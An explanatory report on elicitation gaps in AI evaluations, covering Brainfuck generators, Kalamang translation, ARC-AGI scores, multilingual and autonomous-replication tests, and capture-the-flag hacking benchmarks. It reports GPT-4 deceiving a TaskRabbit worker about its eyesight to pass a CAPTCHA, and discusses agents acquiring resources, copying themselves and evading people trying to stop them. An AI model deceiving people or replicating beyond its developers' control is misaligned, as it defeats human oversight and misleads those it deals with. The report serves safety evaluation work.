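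Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved almost six times as many Brainfuck problems as in *EsoLang-Bench*. If the earlier score really came from GPT-5.4 xhigh, the rest of the agent set-up also made a large difference.

### Advice and working code

The weaker agents did poorly even with the full set-up. Across the four languages, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 11.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%. These low scores would have been hard to predict from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python software, on which all six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 was only 1.4 points behind GPT-5.4 xhigh on that test, so an evaluator who relied on results in the familiar language would have thought the two almost equal.

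The researchers then tried to teach the successful method to three other agents. One version of the help gave written advice drawn from Opus 4.6's work, such as treating Python as a compiler and storing numbers digit by digit. The other added working code. For Brainfuck, this was a library of general functions for building generators, and for Befunge-98, it was a simulator for testing programs, neither of which contained a solved problem.

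| Problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, as many as Opus 4.6 had solved unaided. Sonnet had trouble building tools that worked. It evidently didn't lack the idea, since advice containing the idea had made no difference. When eliciting a model's capabilities, an evaluator who explains a good strategy in the prompt and sees no improvement may conclude that the model has reached its limit, even though a small library could raise its score fivefold.

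The benefit of the agent set-up depends on the model. When the researchers varied the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved steadily on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. An elicitation gap measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap for its successor. A developer could find that an expensive agent set-up adds nothing, drop it from the standard test, and miss a large gain in the next model.

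Nobody in these studies recorded a forecast, so expectations have to be inferred from how Sharma and Chopra interpreted the first result. That interpretation failed mostly because of the set-up, and perhaps a newer model. Human intuition about difficulty probably made the low score look more conclusive than it was. A beginner can solve these problems in Python within minutes, so a programmer who failed nearly all of them in an unfamiliar language, despite having its documentation, would seem to have missed something basic. But a programmer would normally also have an interpreter and a familiar language to write tools in, and would find the work miserable without them.

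### Whether a generator counts as knowing the language

A sceptic could say that GPT-5.4 xhigh does not know Brainfuck, because it solved barely a third of the problems when it had to write the language itself, and that it used its knowledge of Python to avoid Brainfuck. *EsoLang-Bench* was designed to measure whether reasoning transfers to a new language, and on this view the agents did a different task.

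The comparison with the tourist is unfair in one respect, because the agent had to write its own translator, and every function in it depends on knowing exactly what the Brainfuck commands do. Human programmers also rarely write the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, but it would be odd to claim that someone who wrote a compiler doesn't know them. The generators also worked on problem after problem, so they meet Millière and Rathkopf's standard of competence, which is having a method that works on new cases.

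Sharma and colleagues mention a related idea from philosophy, the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner relies on it as other people rely on their brains. An agent's files could be part of what it knows in the same sense. The researchers use the idea only to label what they saw and do not claim that it explains how language models think.

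Splitting "knowing Brainfuck" into separate abilities removes much of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 xhigh can produce almost all simple programs in the language with a generator, and about a third of them by hand. Neither result shows how well it could explain a Brainfuck program somebody else wrote, which would need its own test.

For a threat assessment, the first ability usually matters most, since an attacker has no reason to forbid Python. The distinction matters only where somebody can withhold the tools, for example by offering a model as a chatbot that can't run code. Even then, a user could copy a generator out of the chat and run it elsewhere.

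The result should also make evaluators wary of treating an obscure language as a barrier. Companies run internal systems in languages that hardly appear in public code, and a tester might assume that a model needs to see many examples of such a language before it can attack those systems. GPT-5.4 xhigh needed only a short reference sheet and an interpreter. But the tested languages are public and fully specified, and the model could use the interpreter to see at once what each program did. A secret language without documentation or a copy to practise on would be a much harder target.

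### Learning Kalamang from a book

A learner can't run a sentence of a human language through an interpreter to find errors, as they could with code. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, because linguists had only recently documented it and the models had seen almost none of it. They put a 500-page grammar, a word list and translated sentences into the prompt and asked the models to translate. The models' best scores were 44.7 out of 100 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a measure of how many short letter sequences a translation shares with the correct one. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

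Few people could learn to translate a language from a descriptive grammar, which linguists write for each other rather than for students, so the models' translations might suggest that they had read the explanations and applied them. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) checked this by dividing the book into two parts. One contained the example sentences and words with their translations, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and the other contained the explanations. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with each part and scored its translations with a stricter measure that also accounts for word order.

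| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book's apparent 3.6-point advantage over the examples alone shrank to an insignificant 0.7 when the researchers tidied up the examples and kept their word-by-word notes. A selection of example sentences less than a hundredth of the book's length scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than the whole book.

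Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences alone. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which have far more speakers, with the examples giving scores up to 4 points higher than the full grammar.

Gemini could make some use of grammar when the task called for it. The researchers showed it a Kalamang sentence beside a scrambled copy and asked which was the original. A list of the language's features, such as its rules of word order, improved its choices by up to 8% compared with the whole book, so the form of the information mattered as well as its content.

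The first Kalamang result was real, but it was easy to read too much into. A linguist who could translate Kalamang after studying the grammar could probably also explain its rules, and might be able to learn another difficult subject from a textbook. Gemini's translations are not evidence that it can do either. An evaluator who assumes otherwise could overestimate what a model would gain from, for example, a laboratory manual that explains a procedure without worked examples.

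Gemini 1.5 Flash was one of the cheaper models of 2024, so its failure to use the explanations is weak evidence about current models. GPT-5.4 xhigh learned to program in Brainfuck mostly from a written description with a few short code patterns, so a newer model can apply written rules, at least when it can test its attempts. A good repeat of the Kalamang experiment would give a current agent the explanations and the examples separately, and let it build a dictionary and check its translations against known sentences. If the explanations still didn't help, the lack of feedback would be a likely reason.

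### Dangerous-capability tests outside English

This problem becomes practical when evaluators choose the language of a dangerous-capability test. A model's answers can differ between languages because the training text differs in quantity and content, so testing in one language may not be enough. It can seem enough because a bilingual chemist knows the same chemistry in both languages.

Government AI institutes have studied these differences together. In November 2024, their international network presented its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, including its abilities in several languages. A second exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A third, later that year, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, with some tasks in several languages. Safeguards can be weaker in some languages than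 in English. But the 2025 exercises mostly tested how models behave rather than the most they can do, so they provide only limited evidence about dangerous capabilities outside English.

A low score in another language may also be a poor guide to what its speakers could achieve with the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 60% of a set of tasks in English but only 20% in a smaller language. A user could have the question translated into English and the answer translated back. If each translation preserves the necessary details 90% of the time, the success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%. This resembles the agent's use of a Python generator to produce Brainfuck, since both methods go through a language the model handles better. Going through English would help much less with Kalamang, because translation to and from it is poor.

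English is a sensible first choice for testing the upper limit of a model's abilities, provided that it is the model's strongest language. An English test could still miss some abilities, because a model may have learned certain technical details mainly from Russian or Chinese documents and recall them more readily when asked in that language. The evaluator could check by giving the model the same tasks in both languages and looking for any that it solves only outside English, since an average score would hide them.

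Such a comparison requires people who know both the language and the subject. Without them, testers must use machine translation to prepare the questions and read the answers. A mistranslated quantity can make correct instructions wrong, or the reverse, and the tester would then misjudge the model's ability.

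## Tasks that are trivial for people

A model's failure at something any adult can do is strong evidence of low ability only if capable systems rarely fail in the same way, and some very capable models have failed at trivial tasks most of the time. Yet people judge a model more harshly for these failures than for being unable to program in Brainfuck or read Kalamang, which they readily excuse because hardly anyone can do either.

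The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry". In 2024, leading models often answered two instead of three. GPT-4 receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a single number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from training text that spells words out. A person who had heard a word but never seen it written would have similar trouble counting its letters.

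A model can avoid miscounting the letters in a word by first writing the word one letter at a time, because each letter then gets its own token. Models that reason before they answer often do this, and an agent can count letters with one line of code. The famous mistake was therefore poor evidence about how well a model could reason.

### Counting, rotating and taking another person's view

Models fail in similar ways on tasks presented as pictures. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how much effort people put into paid work. The models came from OpenAI (o3 to GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 2.5 to 3.1) and Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6). Each model attempted each task 20 times from a screenshot, and only exact answers counted.

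| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode letters with a table | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copy distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of nine symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solve a six-by-six Sudoku | 25.0% |

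Counting zeros takes a person patience but no skill, and economists have traditionally regarded addition as more demanding. A model receives the picture as tokens for patches of the image, which need not line up with the digits, and it can't keep its place by pointing, as a person can. It could copy out the table first, but the researchers allowed only 2,048 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Small errors also add up, as they did when GPT-4 decoded ciphers letter by letter. A model that misreads one digit in 100 will read all 150 correctly only 22% of the time (0.99^150), so a score of 27% is compatible with reading nearly every digit correctly.

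Individual models' scores varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. In Wang and colleagues' study, the newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved nearly all the puzzles, which included Sudokus shown as images. Belotti and colleagues recommend visual tasks to economists who want to stop participants from handing the work to AI. Those tasks may soon stop working for this purpose, since a participant who chose the best model for each task could already score at least 75% on all eight.

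Mental rotation was harder still. The models that Tan and colleagues compared with children, which included GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, did little better than chance at telling whether a shape was a rotated copy or a mirror image. But vision networks built for the purpose can do mental rotation very well, so not all neural networks have this weakness. One likely cause is that models learn about images from captioned pictures. A shape and its mirror image would usually get the same caption, so a model gains little from telling them apart.

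Models can fail questions about perception even when the questions are only text. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, 46 kinds of written question on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, know, believe and feel. On questions about what another person perceives, two trained annotators always agreed on the answer, but the models averaged below 30%, little better than guessing among four options. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on judging whether someone knows something from having seen it, a skill children master earlier.

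Tong and colleagues interpret this as Moravec's paradox, but the test's set-up may explain part of the models' weakness. The researchers told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, so most could not work through the scene first, whereas a person could picture it or sketch it. Agreement between annotators shows that a question has a clear answer, but not that it is easy. For one task about imagining a scene from another position, the researchers also created questions by putting new objects into five sets of examples, so a model that misunderstood one layout would fail on every copy. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so repeating the test with current models, and allowing them to reason first, would show how much of the weakness remains.

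### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can beat every human at Go yet be unable to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns a new skill, given its prior knowledge and how much practice it gets.

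The puzzles therefore give only a few examples of each rule and rely on knowledge that everybody has, such as what an object is or what "inside" means. In one of them, the solver has to fill in the areas that green lines enclose. This is an invented miniature version, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
Input          Output
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0      0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
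0 3 0 0 0      0 3 0 0 0
```

A person looking at the coloured picture sees the closed ring at once. A solver given only the digits needs a procedure, such as starting at the edge, marking every 0 it can reach without crossing a 3, and changing any remaining 0 to a 4. After a few example pairs, the solver gets a new input and must produce the output grid with every cell correct.

People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025 and often combines several rules, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

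level score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the AI took)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs four times as many scores about 6%. So a score of 6% can come from an AI that finishes every level slowly or from one that finishes very few levels.

The foundation describes the games as easy for humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments". It accepted a game if at least two out of ten members of the public completed it at first sight, so as many as 80% could fail, though many games had six or more successes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. On that estimate, the gap between people and AI is much narrower than a reader would infer from being told that people score 100% and AI below 1%.

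ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the best models have now beaten all three versions, although the early competition scores and the latest model scores come from slightly different sets of puzzles.

| Version | Early best score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% |

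Both costs and scores have varied widely. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for more than $20 a puzzle. The winner of the 2025 competition spent $0.20 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, but solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%. Competition entries have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model and four graphics processors for twelve hours.

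### Input format and memory

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a person sees a picture, while a model receives text listing more than 4,000 cells. A model's failure might therefore reflect trouble reading the grid rather than poor reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation replied with an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a handcrafted set-up that used the same input format, so it could evidently read the grid well enough to play. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the set-up.

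The reply shows that the format did not make the first game impossible. It doesn't rule out that the format made the game harder, because a handcrafted set-up may also help a model interpret what it reads. It also doesn't cover other features of the official test, one of which mattered a great deal.

In May 2026, ARC Prize analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%, and found three systematic errors in their reasoning, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol played and noticed that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn, whereas the human testers remembered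 their earlier thinking.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer, unlike software written specifically for the test.

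ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test in July. Most of the rise, about 55 points, came from the newer model, and keeping the hidden reasoning added another 37. Later models also score higher when they keep their hidden reasoning. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rises from 70.3% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%.

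Some reported gains are less informative. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%, but the foundation had already shown that a program can score 100% on those games by replaying recorded human moves.

### What the fall of each version showed

Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models far larger without making much progress on ARC-AGI-1. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, so the puzzles tested an ability that size alone had not supplied. People who concluded from the early scores that language models could never solve such puzzles mistook a limit of one way of using the models for a limit of the technology. But o3's success on small coloured grids was not evidence that it could learn any new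 skill as a person does.

The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 are harder to interpret because models may have practised. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to the digits by the correct colours, although nobody had told it which colour each digit stood for. This shows only that the model knew the format, not how much it had practised. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on those that worked. A high score would then measure skill after heavy practice, which Chollet had wanted to exclude. A tiny model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, also scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so about a third of the puzzles evidently require no broad ability.

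ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. Before the launch, it expected that an AI would need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. But in the set-up that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It wrote itself notes in shorthand, recording where objects were and the required order of moves.

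This is good evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar system efficiently, by the measure the test's designers chose in advance. ARC Prize does not call it proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The model is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

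Human intuitions about difficulty had little to do with the original low scores, since the designers deliberately chose games that people could solve and AI could not. But those intuitions probably affected how people interpreted the scores. A person who could not get past the first level of a simple game after dozens of moves would seem to lack basic reasoning, and an observer would be unlikely to ask whether that person had forgotten every previous thought. The time AI took to solve each version is another reason for caution. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in under six months.

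### Mundane steps in tests of autonomous agents

Some dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an agent could keep itself running without its developer's help, by obtaining money and computing power and installing copies of itself. Much of this is routine office work, such as opening an account with a company that rents out servers. The agent also has to keep going after small errors. Early agents were much worse at these tasks than one would have expected from their scores on professional exams.

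Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. In one exercise, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the browser for the model.

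Later that year, METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* tested four simple agents on 12 tasks, and they completed only the easiest. METR warned that these results did not rule out near-future agents completing the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divided autonomous replication into 20 groups of tasks, covering resources, model weights, copying and long-term survival. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions counted. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds just 7% of the time passes it if attempts are independent. Models could already rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would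 keep running.

By December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described two models that succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. The institute still considered successful self-replication under real conditions unlikely. The tests show progress on separate steps, but an agent outside a laboratory would have to complete them in sequence while people tried to stop it.

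### When an easy step stops an attacker

A model's failure at a task that is easy for people can matter a great deal in one threat and not at all in another. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the criminal can open the accounts, solve the CAPTCHAs and read the dials, so the model's trouble with these steps offers no protection. An evaluator of this kind of misuse should let a human do the trivial steps and measure the model on the rest.

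An agent acting alone has no human partner, but it may be able to pay someone to help, as GPT-4 did in METR's exercise. Hiring someone requires money and a way to communicate, and the worker may become suspicious. Whether the step is a bottleneck depends on how easily the agent can get help, which a test of its vision does not measure. A tool can remove an obstacle with less trouble, as Python did for the agents that had to write Brainfuck.

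Barriers that allow repeated attempts are weak even against a model that usually fails. Suppose a website admits anyone who passes a visual check, and an agent passes 27% of the time, the average score for counting zeros. If its attempts are independent and the site allows ten, it has a 96% chance of getting in (1 − 0.73^10). Locking the account after two failures would make the check much more effective.

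Identity checks are easy for most people only because they have a passport and a face. Better reasoning gives an agent neither, so the next model may be no closer to passing a check honestly, though it could still buy or steal an account that somebody else has verified. An evaluator therefore has to determine whether a step stops an agent because the agent lacks an ability or because it lacks something that only a person can legitimately have.

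If an agent fails because it is unreliable, the protection its failures provide may disappear suddenly. An agent that completes each of 20 routine steps 90% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete all 20 in only 12% of attempts. With 99% reliability per step, it will do so in 82%. The first agent looks clumsy to an observer and the second looks competent, although their reliability per step differs by only nine percentage points. The speed at which AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a developer who relies on such clumsiness may have only months to prepare better protection.

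A mundane obstacle can also keep an evaluator from testing the steps that follow it. If an agent fails to open an account in every run, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have rented a server, installed a copy of itself and kept it running. The evaluator can find out by opening the account for the agent, recording the help and letting the run continue, as METR's researcher did by operating GPT-4's browser. The unaided score shows what the agent can do alone today, and the aided score shows what it could do once a tool, an accomplice or a newer model has removed the first obstacle.

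## Hacking tests and the effect of a better set-up

Computer security researchers often rerun each other's tests with better tools, so the effect of removing an obstacle is easier to see there than in most fields. Most of these tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can check the string, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. Students and professionals competed at such tasks long before language models did, and evaluators adopted both the tasks and the competitors' sense of which ones are hard.

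### How people set the difficulty

Some difficulty levels refer to education or experience. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI, models could do apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones (typically ten years or more) in 2025.

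*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) instead measures difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team needed to solve a task. Its 40 tasks come from professional competitions, and the longest first-solve time was 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without help, the agents of 2024 solved no task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. A year later, the best reported score on Cybench was 82%.

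First-solve time usefully comes from real competitions, but it measures only the fastest team, so it depends on how many teams took part. Suppose that teams work independently, need ten hours on average, and have the same chance of finishing in every minute they are still working. The first of ten teams will then finish after one hour on average, and the first of 100 after six minutes, so the same task looks ten times easier in the larger competition.

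Extra time also helps people and models differently. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several competitions in 2025. In one that lasted several days, Claude solved nearly half the challenges in under an hour but gained little from the remaining days.

Results from the security company Irregular show how poorly such labels can fit a model. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware, and its challenges are labelled easy, medium, hard or elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates as 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium and 17% on hard. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved an elite challenge. Small differences between levels may be due to chance, but a tester who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the easy challenges might well have skipped the hard ones, where it did no worse.

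### School-level tasks

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 29%. That September, the developers of an agent called EnIGMA reported that it had solved 72 of 100, and credited new interactive tools. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%, without those tools.

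Their changes were ordinary. They showed the agent its full command history, installed programs it had tried to use, raised the limit from 10 actions to 30, and allowed five attempts per task. They also had it write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) had already tried versions of these two prompting methods on other programming tasks in *InterCode*, the paper that introduced the underlying test software.

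The 29% and the 95% come from different companies' models, so the gap between them could partly reflect the models rather than the set-up. But Turtayev and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in roughly the original set-up, where it did about as badly as Gemini had.

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original, GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
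| Improved, GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved, GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to 79 without help from another model, and using the newer o1-preview as a planner added only two more. The better set-up and the extra attempts therefore explain nearly all of the rise. In the original set-up, however, o1-preview solved 49 tasks in one attempt, 23 more than GPT-4o. A stronger model can partly make up for a poor set-up, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from each.

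An evaluator who responded to GPT-4o's low score only by repeating the same test would have missed most of its ability. If the model had had a 30% chance of solving each task, ten attempts per task would have solved about 97% of them (1 − 0.7^10). It solved only about half, so it must have had almost no chance on many tasks in that set-up.

The last step, from 72% to 95%, is smaller than it looks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because the tasks relied on internet resources that were no longer available, while EnIGMA's score covered all 100. Counting the 15 as failures would lower the 95% to 81%. The models' training data may also have included some of the answers. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers would have helped GPT-4o in the original set-up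 too, so they don't readily explain its improvement.

Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast for InterCode-CTF. Turtayev and colleagues write that the DeepMind result had suggested models were poor at hacking. The school-level label probably made that conclusion more convincing, because a person who fails most of a high-school exercise is unlikely to succeed at a professional one. The conclusion could also have discouraged researchers from trying harder, but the published results don't show whether it did. They do show that the extra effort was modest, since scores rose steadily over some weeks of work.

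### A test without tools

In April 2024, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) gave models small programs containing security flaws and asked for an input that would trigger the flaw. The paper was similarly pessimistic, concluding that language models still had some way to go and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test's set-up "seems unrealistically difficult". The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with only the answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Google's alternative, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, search the code, run Python scripts and observe the program as it ran. Software then checked each proposed solution.

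Google reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Both kinds of test involve errors in how a program handles memory. The 0.24 and 0.76 seem to come from different models, because GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76 but had scored 0.16 in Meta's test. Some of the memory-corruption tests had an unintended easy solution, so Glazunov and Brand removed it and reran those tests. The table uses the corrected results.

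| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Every row is for the same model, so a newer model can't explain these gains. On the buffer-overflow tests, tools and room to reason raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 in a single attempt, and repeated attempts account for the rest of the gain. On the memory-corruption tests, the same changes added only 0.06 in a single attempt but made repeated attempts much more productive. Better marking also helped. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt rose from 0.12 to 0.26 when Google added a more sensitive way of detecting crashes, with no change to the model or prompt.

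Meta's researchers could have avoided the problem by giving more thought to what makes the task hard for people. A security expert who had to find such a flaw without notes, tools or a second try would probably fail too. Glazunov and Brand designed Naptime around the way human researchers work, though they acknowledged that this need not be the best way for a model. People's experience was a good guide to the tools the task required, but not to whether a model could do it.

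The better set-up did little for the weakest model. With 20 attempts on the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime and 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and use a flaw in the program. Written advice had barely helped the agents that struggled with Brainfuck, however, so an evaluator can't know in advance whether a model lacks an instruction or the skill to follow it.

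### Chatbot users and an agent at RAND

People rather than models took the first test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models. The researchers measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one.

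Each participant tried to complete simulated attacks from start to finish. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one.

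| | Trial with people | Retest with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the steps | The participant, with advice from a chatbot | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved them all |

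The whole retest cost less than $20 in model use. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

RAND changed both the model and the set-up, so its two studies can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages.

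Other evidence from 2025 suggests that the models could do more than they showed in the chat format. In a 48-hour competition with about 150 human teams, four AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. One of the teams behind the agents had spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another had spent only 17 hours improving prompts for existing ones. But that competition covered cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, while RAND's attacks had to be completed from beginning to end, so the 2025 models might have failed at them even when run as agents.

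The participants' expectations may have mattered too. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think this was partly because it motivated them to carry on. Someone who believes a task is too hard for them may stop after a few failures, while an agent continues until it runs out of budget. The trial did not measure how much giving up contributed to the failures.

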